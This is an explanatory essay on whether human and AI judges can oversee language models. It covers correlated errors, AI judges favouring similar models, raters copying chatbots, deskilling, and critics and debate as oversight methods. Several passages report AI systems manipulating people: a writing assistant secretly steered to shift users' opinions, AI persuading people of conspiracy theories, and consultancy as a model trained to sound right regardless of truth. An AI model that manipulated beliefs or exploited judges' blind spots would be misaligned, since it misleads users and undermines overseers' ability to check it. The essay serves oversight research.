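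Two of the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, were right 90% and 87% of the time, and their answers resembled people's less closely. This is consistent with the results from Richardson and colleagues, who looked at which mistakes models made on problems designed to produce fallacies. That difference doesn't make people good judges of these models. Even if a person's errors were completely independent of GPT-5.2's, out of every 100 answers the person would catch about 9 of the 13 wrong ones and reject about 25 of the 87 correct ones.

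Researchers can also study reasoning with visual puzzles, which are unlikely to contain a popular falsehood. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) analysed mistakes on ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small changes to a program that solved the puzzle. The researchers kept a changed program only if it produced exactly that wrong answer.

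About half of the wrong answers from people and models could be reproduced in this way. Both people and models tended to use a rule that was too simple or that explained only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the task was to select the least common object, but one wrong answer fitted the rule "select the rightmost object", which worked for the first two examples and failed on the third. The extent of such mistakes in models depended on their reasoning effort, which suggests that limited effort is part of the cause.

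A program that reproduces an answer doesn't prove that the solver followed the program's rule, as LeGris and colleagues acknowledge. Two solvers who both oversimplify may also produce different wrong grids, and a judge comparing them would still notice the disagreement. For oversight, it matters whether the judge and the model make the same mistake on the same item.

### Errors that models share with one another

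Researchers have measured this most thoroughly by comparing models with other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two large public sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong option:

| | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
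|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low standard for comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two models with the same basic architecture did so about 8 points more often. More accurate models shared more of their errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

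Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that resembles Cohen's kappa but corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure compares their observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

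In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, the judge and the model agree on 86% of questions, compared with 74% if their errors were independent. *κ* is therefore (0.86 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.46. For multiple-choice questions, the full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of this trend.

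Wrong reference answers could explain some of the mistakes that models appear to share. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and two models both answer those 20 questions correctly. They will seem to have made 20 identical mistakes. These false mistakes are a tenth of the total if the models are weak and also share 180 real mistakes, but half if the models are strong and share only 20 real ones.

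*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small comparison of newer models on 46 graduate-level science questions, suggests that models from different companies often make the same errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. Both models gave these shared wrong answers with high confidence. GPT-4.1 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be due to chance.

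#### Consequences for AI judges

When an AI judge shares an error with the model it evaluates, it marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company. The judges underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge that has the wrong answer marks the right one as an error.

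In an example from Goel and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged answers from two other models. It marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, where the researchers could check the answers, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

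Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, and the larger models improved more when the two had made different mistakes before this training. This is a reason to look for raters whose errors differ from a model's, although the study involved no human raters.

A different kind of judge might make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, an AI judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, with three language models that reason before they give a verdict. The judges scored about 5,000 items that people had already rated, for example by judging whether an essay met a certain standard of grammar.

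On 84 of Jev's most confident errors on items with graded scales, the language models repeated its wrong verdict in 242 of 252 cases (96%), compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. For a second judge of the same kind, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of the language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

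"Wrong" here means different from the human ratings, but people disagreed with one another about 62 of the 72 confident errors that several people had rated. The original raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions didn't mention. Rao and Callison-Burch list this and shared training data as possible causes, and state that their results can't distinguish between them. They suggest giving the same instructions to untrained readers. If those readers gave the same scores as the AI judges, the missing conventions would be the more likely explanation.

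These four studies compare models with each other, so they can't show how often people would make the same mistakes. The study of rubric judges couldn't detect an error that people and AI judges share, because it treats the human ratings as correct. A direct test would give people and models the same questions without outside help, count how often they chose the same wrong answer, and establish the right answers independently of both groups' opinions.

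### The circularity objection

A sceptic could argue that the problem goes deeper than any correlation:

1. To find out whether a source is reliable, people have to compare it with other things they believe.
2. Those beliefs also came from sources, such as books, teachers, memory and their own eyes.
3. To check those sources, people have to rely on some of them again.
4. People therefore can't test all of their sources from outside, and neither can a model that has only its training text.
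5. A human judge is therefore not an external guide.

The philosopher William Alston called the problem in the third step epistemic circularity. In his 1986 paper of that name, he argued that people can't make a good case that sense perception is reliable without using what they have learned through it. To test an optician's chart against someone's eyesight, for example, somebody has to look at the chart. Alston did not conclude that perceptual beliefs are unjustified, but he recognised that someone who trusts a crystal ball could defend it in the same circular way.

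The first four steps are hard to dispute, but the fifth doesn't follow from them. Neither condition for an external guide requires proof that all of the guide's sources are reliable. For example, a passenger can correct a misprinted departure time by watching the train leave, without first settling every doubt about whether eyesight is reliable.

#### Independence from the particular error

According to this reply, a check only has to be independent of the error in question. The advice about the flat is a good test. If the lawyer looks up specific performance in another old commentary, she will probably find the same error repeated. If she reads the amended Act, she will find the error, even though the model's training text probably included the Act as well. She knows that a statute overrides any number of commentaries on the old law, so she doesn't choose between versions of the rule by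 how often each appears.

The same check fails for the contract older than the amendment, because the question there is how courts apply the Act. A second set of law reports might repeat the 2022 ruling, but the Supreme Court's own record of the case would show that the court recalled the judgment in 2024. So whether she has an independent check can change from one question to the next, even within the same contract.

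An experiment with AI judges supports the idea that evidence can matter more than who examines it. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took correct records of AI agents working with patients' files and planted an error in each of 416 copies. In some, the agent ordered a drug without first looking up a required laboratory result. Six AI judges then evaluated the correct and faulty versions.

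When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct versions. They flagged faulty versions no more often than correct ones if the error had not changed the answer. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data it had received from files, they flagged those faulty versions 81 percentage points more often than the correct ones. Two of the six judges were the same models that had acted as agents, so even a closely related judge can find errors if it has the right evidence.

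But these were planted errors, which the judges had no particular tendency to make. If an agent and a judge had both learned the wrong dose for a drug, the judge might see exactly what the agent ordered in the patient's file and still find no reason to object.

#### Sources other than text

People also learn from perception, measurement, practice and unwritten local knowledge. Each can expose a falsehood common in text, but none does so reliably.

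Nearly everyone has seen soup cool on a table, yet many people in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment still got the question about the stove wrong. They would probably have answered correctly with a bowl of soup in front of them. Perception is therefore most useful when a judge looks at the thing in question instead of relying on a general impression. Even then it can mislead, as when seeing a stone fall faster than a feather seems to confirm the false belief that heavier objects always fall faster.

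Measurement can correct such impressions. If the seller's brochure gives the flat's area as 90 square metres and the model repeats the figure, the lawyer can have someone measure the rooms. If the total is 70, the brochure may be wrong, or it may include a share of the staircases and other common areas, as some Indian property listings do. The measurement is independent of the brochure, but the lawyer still needs the contract's definition of "area" to know whether the seller has broken a promise.

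Practitioners learn from the results of their work. A lawyer who regularly brings claims for specific performance will learn how local courts apply the amendment, perhaps before any commentary describes it. But experience can't correct a mistaken belief if the results would look the same whether or not the belief was true. Doctors bled patients for centuries, encouraged by recoveries that would have happened anyway.

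Local knowledge is most useful for facts about a particular case. Suppose the building's caretaker tells the buyer that the seller has already let another family move in. No training text contains this, and it could change what the lawyer asks the court to do. The caretaker could be mistaken, but his mistake would be independent of the model's, and the lawyer can visit the flat to check. His knowledge doesn't help her decide whether the amendment covers an older contract.

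She could tell the model about the new occupants, and it might give better advice, but the correction would still have come from someone who had been to the building.

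## When judges' own knowledge and skill come to depend on AI

The lawyer could correct the advice about the flat because she had the amended Act, the Supreme Court's record, her experience of local courts and a caretaker who had seen the new occupants. None of these came from a language model. In a few years, she might go months without reading a statute, discuss a case with a chatbot all morning, and then check similar advice against an article that someone wrote with a chatbot.

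A judge can lose her independence from a model in four ways. The sources she checks may come from AI, or she may leave the rating to an AI. Conversations with AI may change her opinions, and skills she no longer uses may decline.

### Checking against AI-written sources

Suppose a lawyer catches 80% of a model's errors when she checks them against an independent source. When the source derives from the same model, it usually repeats the error, and she catches only 10%. If half of her sources are derived, her catch rate is

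0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%

These percentages are assumptions. She might not notice the drop, because a derived source looks like confirmation. If the model is wrong 10% of the time and she never rejects a correct answer, about 2% of the answers that pass her check are wrong when all her sources are independent, and almost 6% are wrong when half her sources are derived.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of AI text on the web. It is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that AI developers use for training. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. Since January 2025, the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

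Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so the researchers corrected for them. They used pages from before 2022 to measure how often a detector flags human writing, and test texts of known origin to measure how often it recognises AI writing. Suppose a detector flags 5% of human pages, 80% of AI pages and 23% of all pages. If *x* is the true share of AI pages, then 0.80*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*) = 0.23, so *x* is 24%. The researchers used two detectors and allowed their error rates to differ between languages. They also allowed the rate of false alarms to differ between kinds of site.

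| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites most central to the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Sites least central to it | 27.5% |

The share of errors that the lawyer in the example catches therefore depends on the source. If every AI page derived from the model and no other page did, the lawyer would catch about 59% of errors using .com pages and 76% using .gov pages.

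The real share of derived sources could be lower than these figures, because a page edited with AI can be accurate and a different model may not have made the same mistake. It could also be higher, because people can take an article's substance from a model and write every word themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes about them. A detector would not flag the article, although its content is the model's answer. Writers who all relied on Google's top results caused a similar problem before, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

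### Raters who use AI to rate

Developers hire raters to get human judgements, but a rater who is paid a fixed amount per task can earn more by pasting the tasks into a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) checked whether workers did this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They paid 44 workers a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract and received 46 summaries. They then trained a classifier to detect AI-written summaries, using people's summaries from an earlier study and ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. It classified 21 of the new summaries (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) when they required near certainty.

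Records of the workers' typing and pasting supported the result. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier attributed all five to people. Another 13 involved pasting but had little text in common with the abstract, and the classifier attributed 10 of those to AI.

The sample was small, and summarising is easy for chatbots. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), the share was around 30%. It fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and made AI harder to use, for instance by disabling copying and pasting.

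Both studies are three years old and concern writing tasks. When raters compare two answers, they may leave only a click, which text detectors cannot examine, so it is harder to find out how many of them use AI.

Even a minority of such raters can determine the outcome. Suppose 40 of 101 raters copy the verdict of the same chatbot, while the others judge independently and are each right 60% of the time. When the chatbot is wrong, at least 51 of the other 61 raters would have to be right to outvote the 40, but on average only about 37 will be, so the majority is almost certain to be wrong. When the chatbot is right, the majority is almost certain to be right too. The panel is therefore only about as accurate as the chatbot.

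Copying AI answers makes raters agree with each other more often, which might even reassure the developer. If the raters consulted the model that the developer is training, their approval would reinforce its mistakes.

### Opinions that change in conversation

A rater who reaches her own verdict may still have taken some of her views from a model. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while the others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions steered the suggestions toward either a positive or a negative answer.

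Both the posts and the participants' answers to a later survey moved considerably towards the assistant's side. The researchers designed the assistant to be one-sided and picked a topic on which they expected few people to have entrenched views. The experiment therefore shows that a writing assistant can change opinions, but not how much ordinary assistants change them or how long the change lasts.

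In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how long such changes last. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person trying to persuade them. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

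The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05.

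Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation therefore does little lasting damage to a judge's independence. Someone who discusses her work with a chatbot every day might be affected more, but the experiments did not test that.

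Shifts in raters' opinions also matter when a developer asks about their preferences rather than about facts. If a rater prefers a friendly tone because her chatbot has one, the developer learns less about what people would want without the chatbot's influence.

### Skills that decline without practice

The most prominent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths during the examination. It compared 795 colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%,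 a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

All 19 doctors were experienced, so the result can't be explained by beginners who had never learned to work without AI. But the comparison between the two periods was observational, and the periods may have differed in other ways. Once the centres had the AI, they chose at random, by date, which examinations would use it. That randomisation doesn't make the later patients comparable to the earlier ones, who may have been more likely to have adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but not for everything that could have mattered. The centres also became busier, with total examinations, including those using AI, rising from 795 to 1,382, and hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas.

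The results of the examinations with the AI strengthen these objections. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. Since such systems usually raise detection rates, something about the patients or the workload may have changed, or the doctors may have become less attentive in both kinds of examination.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn, so the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a prompt, a habit they could perhaps unlearn quickly. Either explanation would worry a hospital that relies on doctors to find growths the AI misses, because the AI gives no prompt for those.

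Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, discuss a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and others in which people wrote essays with or without a language model. Most of those who used the model could not quote from their own essays. When they later had to write without it, they did worse than people who had never used it. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence because the study was small and short, and neuroscientists dispute what its brain activity measurements mean.

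More reliable AI might not prevent this loss of skill. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that people who can get correct answers from AI have less reason to understand why those answers are correct, and so become less able to evaluate answers in their own field. Hila offers no data, but the argument is consistent with the claim by Mitchell and colleagues that overseeing agents reduces the skill that oversight requires.

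### Whether shared knowledge narrows

If enough people rely on AI, the knowledge available to everyone could also shrink. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulated how this might happen in a community of 25 people. He represented knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Each round works like this:

1. Each person chooses to learn in the traditional way, to learn from a cheaper AI, or not to learn at all. Traditional learning gives them a random sample from the whole curve. The AI gives them a sample from the middle only, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average.
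2. Their reward depends on how much their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth. They can't know this beforehand, so they estimate it from the results of earlier rounds.
3. The 100 most recent samples from both kinds of learning make up public knowledge.

A lawyer learning the traditional way would read the judgments, including the few about contracts older than the amendment, while one learning from AI would read a summary of how courts usually decide.

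Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when the AI cost the same as traditional learning and 0.22 when the AI was 20% cheaper.

Turnover between generations matters because each new generation assumes the ideas it inherits are the only ones, so an idea that one generation neglects is lost to the next. When Peterson removed this turnover, public knowledge still lost some of its tails but did not keep narrowing.

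People can prevent much of the narrowing if they notice it. Knowledge brings a higher reward when few people have it, so those who quickly recognise its value return to traditional learning even though it costs more. The narrowing is also smaller when AI is only slightly cheaper than traditional learning, and when the AI covers a wider range of ideas. When the AI left out only ideas more than two standard deviations from the average, the omission had little effect.

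Peterson calls the curve a metaphor, and his results depend on settings he chose for illustration. The simulation shows how easy access to common ideas could narrow knowledge, but it can't predict whether this will happen.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI leaves out rare ideas. In its model, a lawyer who works through a case learns about her client's situation and adds a little to what other lawyers know about the law. If an AI gives her accurate advice about her client, she has less reason to do that work, so other lawyers learn less from her.

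Kallel and El Louadi simplify the argument to one equation. If *G* is the stock of shared knowledge, *δ* the share that disappears each period, *e* people's effort and *λ* the amount each unit of effort adds, then the next period's stock is

(1 − *δ*)*G* + *λe*

The stock of shared knowledge stops changing when *δG* = *λe*, so *G* settles at *λe*/*δ*. If AI halves people's effort, it eventually halves shared knowledge too. As general knowledge falls, effort also becomes less rewarding, so people may cut it further. In the full model, shared knowledge can disappear if the AI is accurate enough and people reduce their effort sharply in response. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this less likely.

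Kallel and El Louadi object that nobody has measured how sharply people reduce their effort. Questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other publicly, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats, or using the time they save to solve harder problems and share the results. Kallel and El Louadi also criticise the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and his co-authors did examine a version in which AI generates some knowledge, and found that some shared knowledge would then survive a collapse.

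Relying on copied answers is especially risky when the facts change, as the law on specific performance did in 2018. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and others in which people could learn for themselves or copy an AI that tracked people's average belief. These reproduced Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off because fewer people find out for themselves how the world has changed. The paradox disappeared when people learned for themselves after a copied answer failed. A lawyer who loses a case by relying on the old rule will probably read the Act, but one whose client settles for too little may never discover the mistake.

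### How AI can correct people

AI can also correct false beliefs that many people share. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

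The researchers had asked the AI to argue against the conspiracy theories. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which AI persuaded people to believe such theories. Whether these conversations make people better judges therefore depends on what the AI argues for and how accurate it is.

AI can also lead people to sources they would not have found alone. The lawyer could ask a model for recent judgments about older contracts and then read them herself. She would still depend on the model to find the judgments, and it might miss one, but she would know their contents from her own reading.

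Working with AI can also teach people skills. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that an AI assistant increased the number of problems customer-support agents solved per hour by about 15%, and that less experienced agents gained most. During outages of the assistant, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before using it.

Someone who learns from a model can become more knowledgeable but worse at checking that model. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 of 100 questions. A lawyer is wrong on 20 of the same questions, including 2 of the model's 10, so she can catch the model's other 8 errors. After years of learning from the model, she is wrong on only 12, but these include 9 of the model's 10, so she can catch only one of its errors.

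### Missing long-term measurements

None of these studies followed the same judges for years. Visokay and colleagues measured how many pages contain AI text, but not how much of what judges consult comes from a model's answers. The estimates of AI use among crowd workers come from summarising tasks in 2023, and don't show how many raters now use AI to compare answers. Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for up to ten months, but did not study the effect of daily use. The colonoscopy study can't show whether doctors' detection rates would have kept falling, levelled off or recovered with practice.

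A longer study could randomly assign some judges to work regularly without AI and let the others use it as they liked. Every few months, both groups would look for errors without AI. Some would be errors the AI tends to make, and others would be unrelated errors that are about as hard to find. If the judges who used AI became worse at finding both kinds, they would probably have lost skill or attention. If they became worse only at finding the AI's errors, they would more likely have adopted its mistakes. The study would ideally begin before the judges had used AI much, which may already be impossible in many professions.

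## Helping the judge with critics, debate and divided tasks

A lawyer who no longer reads many statutes could ask a second AI to help her check the advice about the flat. The second AI might point out that the advice leaves out the 2018 amendment, argue the opposite case, or split the question into parts she can answer herself. These are methods of scalable oversight, which aims to let people evaluate systems more capable than they are. They share the idea that someone who can't judge an answer alone may be able to judge it with help.

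A good model can make people more accurate even if they don't check its answers. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone can reach 90% by copying a model that is right 90% of the time, without catching any of its errors. If the same person reaches 85% with the model's help, they have improved by 25 points but are still less accurate than the model. A method of oversight therefore has to make judges more accurate than they would be if they accepted every answer the model gave.

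### Talking to the model before answering

An early experiment seemed to pass this test easily. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people two kinds of multiple-choice question and let them chat freely with an Anthropic model. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. The others were about a roughly 5,000-word story, and participants had five minutes to read the story and answer a question.

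| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The participants described sensible ways of checking. On the exam questions, some asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, or asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation in between. On the story questions, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked it up.

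Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign that this questioning helped on the exams. Participants sent on average 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Hard questions may lead to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that questioning was useless. But it fits a simpler strategy, in which people answer what they know and copy the model on everything else.

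A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. Suppose people know the answers to some exam questions and guess among the four options on the rest. To be right 57.2% of the time, they would have to know about 43% of the answers. When the researchers asked the model for an answer directly, it was also right 57.2% of the time. If it did equally well on the questions people didn't know, copying it on those would bring their score to

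43% + 57% × 0.572 ≈ 76%

Participants scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the model probably did worse on questions that people found hard, and participants may have got better answers from it than a direct question did. Still, the whole gain could have happened without anyone recognising a bad argument.

This strategy catches an error only if the person already knows the answer, which will probably happen less often as models improve.

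Prior knowledge can't explain the results for the story questions, because nobody knew the stories beforehand. The model could direct people to a passage they would not have found in five minutes, and they could read it themselves. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on this task.

The experiment had only five participants for each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who did better than the model without its help, because they wanted to study people who knew less than the model. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which an overseer of a more capable system couldn't count on. Confidence was a poor guide to the remaining errors. On the 84 exam questions where the participants' combined vote had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

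### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). Others, who also read a short argument written by the model for each option, were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

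The main experiment gave people more time and access to other sources. The 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom, each worked through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability that each option was correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and revised their estimate again.

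GPT-4 also gave half of the participants six suggestions about what to look into, which were meant to help them test that particular answer.

Participants with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer without research.

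For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that 39% of the suggestions would probably lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. The figure was only 55% for suggestions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. In the first of two waves of participants, people with the suggestions did slightly but significantly worse than those without. In the second wave, there was no significant difference. Following the suggestions may have taken time and attention away from looking for mistakes.

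Participants in both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote that after failing to understand the legal material, they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Looking for a contradiction and finding none can justify more confidence in an answer. Suppose someone thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and that 20 minutes of research would expose 30% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If they do the research and find nothing wrong, the probability that the answer is right rises to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%.

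But this reasoning can't explain an average increase across the wrong answers. The research would reveal the mistake in 30% of them, where confidence would fall to zero, and confidence in the other 70% would rise to 81%, so the average would fall from 75% to about 57%. Whatever they believed at first, people who weigh evidence correctly should on average become less confident in a wrong answer as they learn more about it. The participants became more confident, which suggests that they read too much into what they found. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and think people may have raised their confidence whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, even ones that did not settle the question.

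The result comes from only 12 wrong answers in subjects that the participants mostly didn't know, and a property lawyer would presumably have done better on the contract questions. The participants' confidence also rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value, though not enough to do better than accepting every answer.

### Training a model to find faults

GPT-4's suggestions showed people where to look but didn't explain what was wrong. A critic is a model trained to read a question and an answer, quote parts of the answer and explain what seems wrong with each. For example, if it names an amendment that a memo overlooks, a lawyer can look it up in a few minutes.

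Training a critic on people's ratings raises an obvious problem, since people who can't find the errors in an answer can't easily tell a good critique from one that merely sounds thorough. OpenAI's researchers had a clever solution to this in 2024. As McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe, they trained a critic called CriticGPT mostly on programs with bugs that people had planted:

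1. A contractor takes a program written by ChatGPT, inserts a subtle bug and writes a description of it. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug at least once in three attempts.
2. Models write several critiques of the altered program.
3. The contractor, who knows where the bug is, rates whether each critique finds it, whether it invents other problems or quibbles over trivial ones, and how helpful it is overall.
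4. The developers train a reward model to predict these ratings, and then train the critic to score well on it.

The researchers could also adjust how readily the critic reported problems. They had it write several critiques of each program, scored each critique with a reward model, added a bonus for every passage it criticised, and kept the critique with the highest total. With a larger bonus, the critic found more real bugs but also reported more imaginary ones.

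CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the same programs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with natural errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than those working alone. They found about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

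So the people in these teams helped mainly by filtering out false alarms, which can matter a lot. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are faulty, and a critic finds the fault in 8 of them but also complains about 30 of the 90 correct ones. A reviewer who acts on 90% of the valid complaints and 10% of the invalid ones will, on average, repair 7.2 programs and spoil 3. If the reviewer acts on 30% of the invalid complaints, they will spoil 9, which is more than they repair. Whether a critic helps therefore depends on how well the judge can tell real faults from false ones. This is easier with a program, which the judge can run, than with a legal argument.

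The tests could not show how well CriticGPT catches errors that people and models share. People had planted the bugs in one set of programs, and an earlier rater had already noticed the bugs in the other, so neither set of bugs could include a model's own mistake that nobody had noticed. CriticGPT and ChatGPT also started from the same trained model, and AI judges tend to be lenient towards models whose mistakes resemble their own. However, CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, so it could find at least some mistakes that people had overlooked in a closely related model's output.

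### Setting two models against each other

A critic can be wrong too, and the judge may not be able to tell. One response is to let another model criticise the critique. Geoffrey Irving and others developed this idea in 2018 into a method called debate, in which two equally capable models defend opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. In the version that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, it works like this:

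1. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story. Each has to defend one of two answers to a question about it, and one of the answers is correct.
2. Both write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time. They can quote the story, and software marks each quotation that matches the text.
3. They read each other's arguments and write again, for three rounds in total.
4. The judge, who has not read the story, chooses an answer.

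A developer could then train the model to win such debates, but this would make it more truthful only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, state the assumption as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For instance, if a debater claims that the story's hero never left Earth, the opponent can quote the line in which he lands on Mars. The assumption fails if a false claim takes a sentence to make and ten pages to refute, or if the judge can't follow the refutation.

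Both teams compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human approval, where a model may learn to sound right whether or not it is. Their debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team.

| Accuracy of the judge | Debate | Consultancy | No expert |
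|---|---|---|---|
| People judging human experts (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | not reported |
| People judging AI experts (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| AI judging AI experts (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

In both studies, human judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But when Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the expert, debate did no better than consultancy. They suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that their instructions hadn't brought out its abilities. Khan and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4 and had it write 16 drafts of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one.

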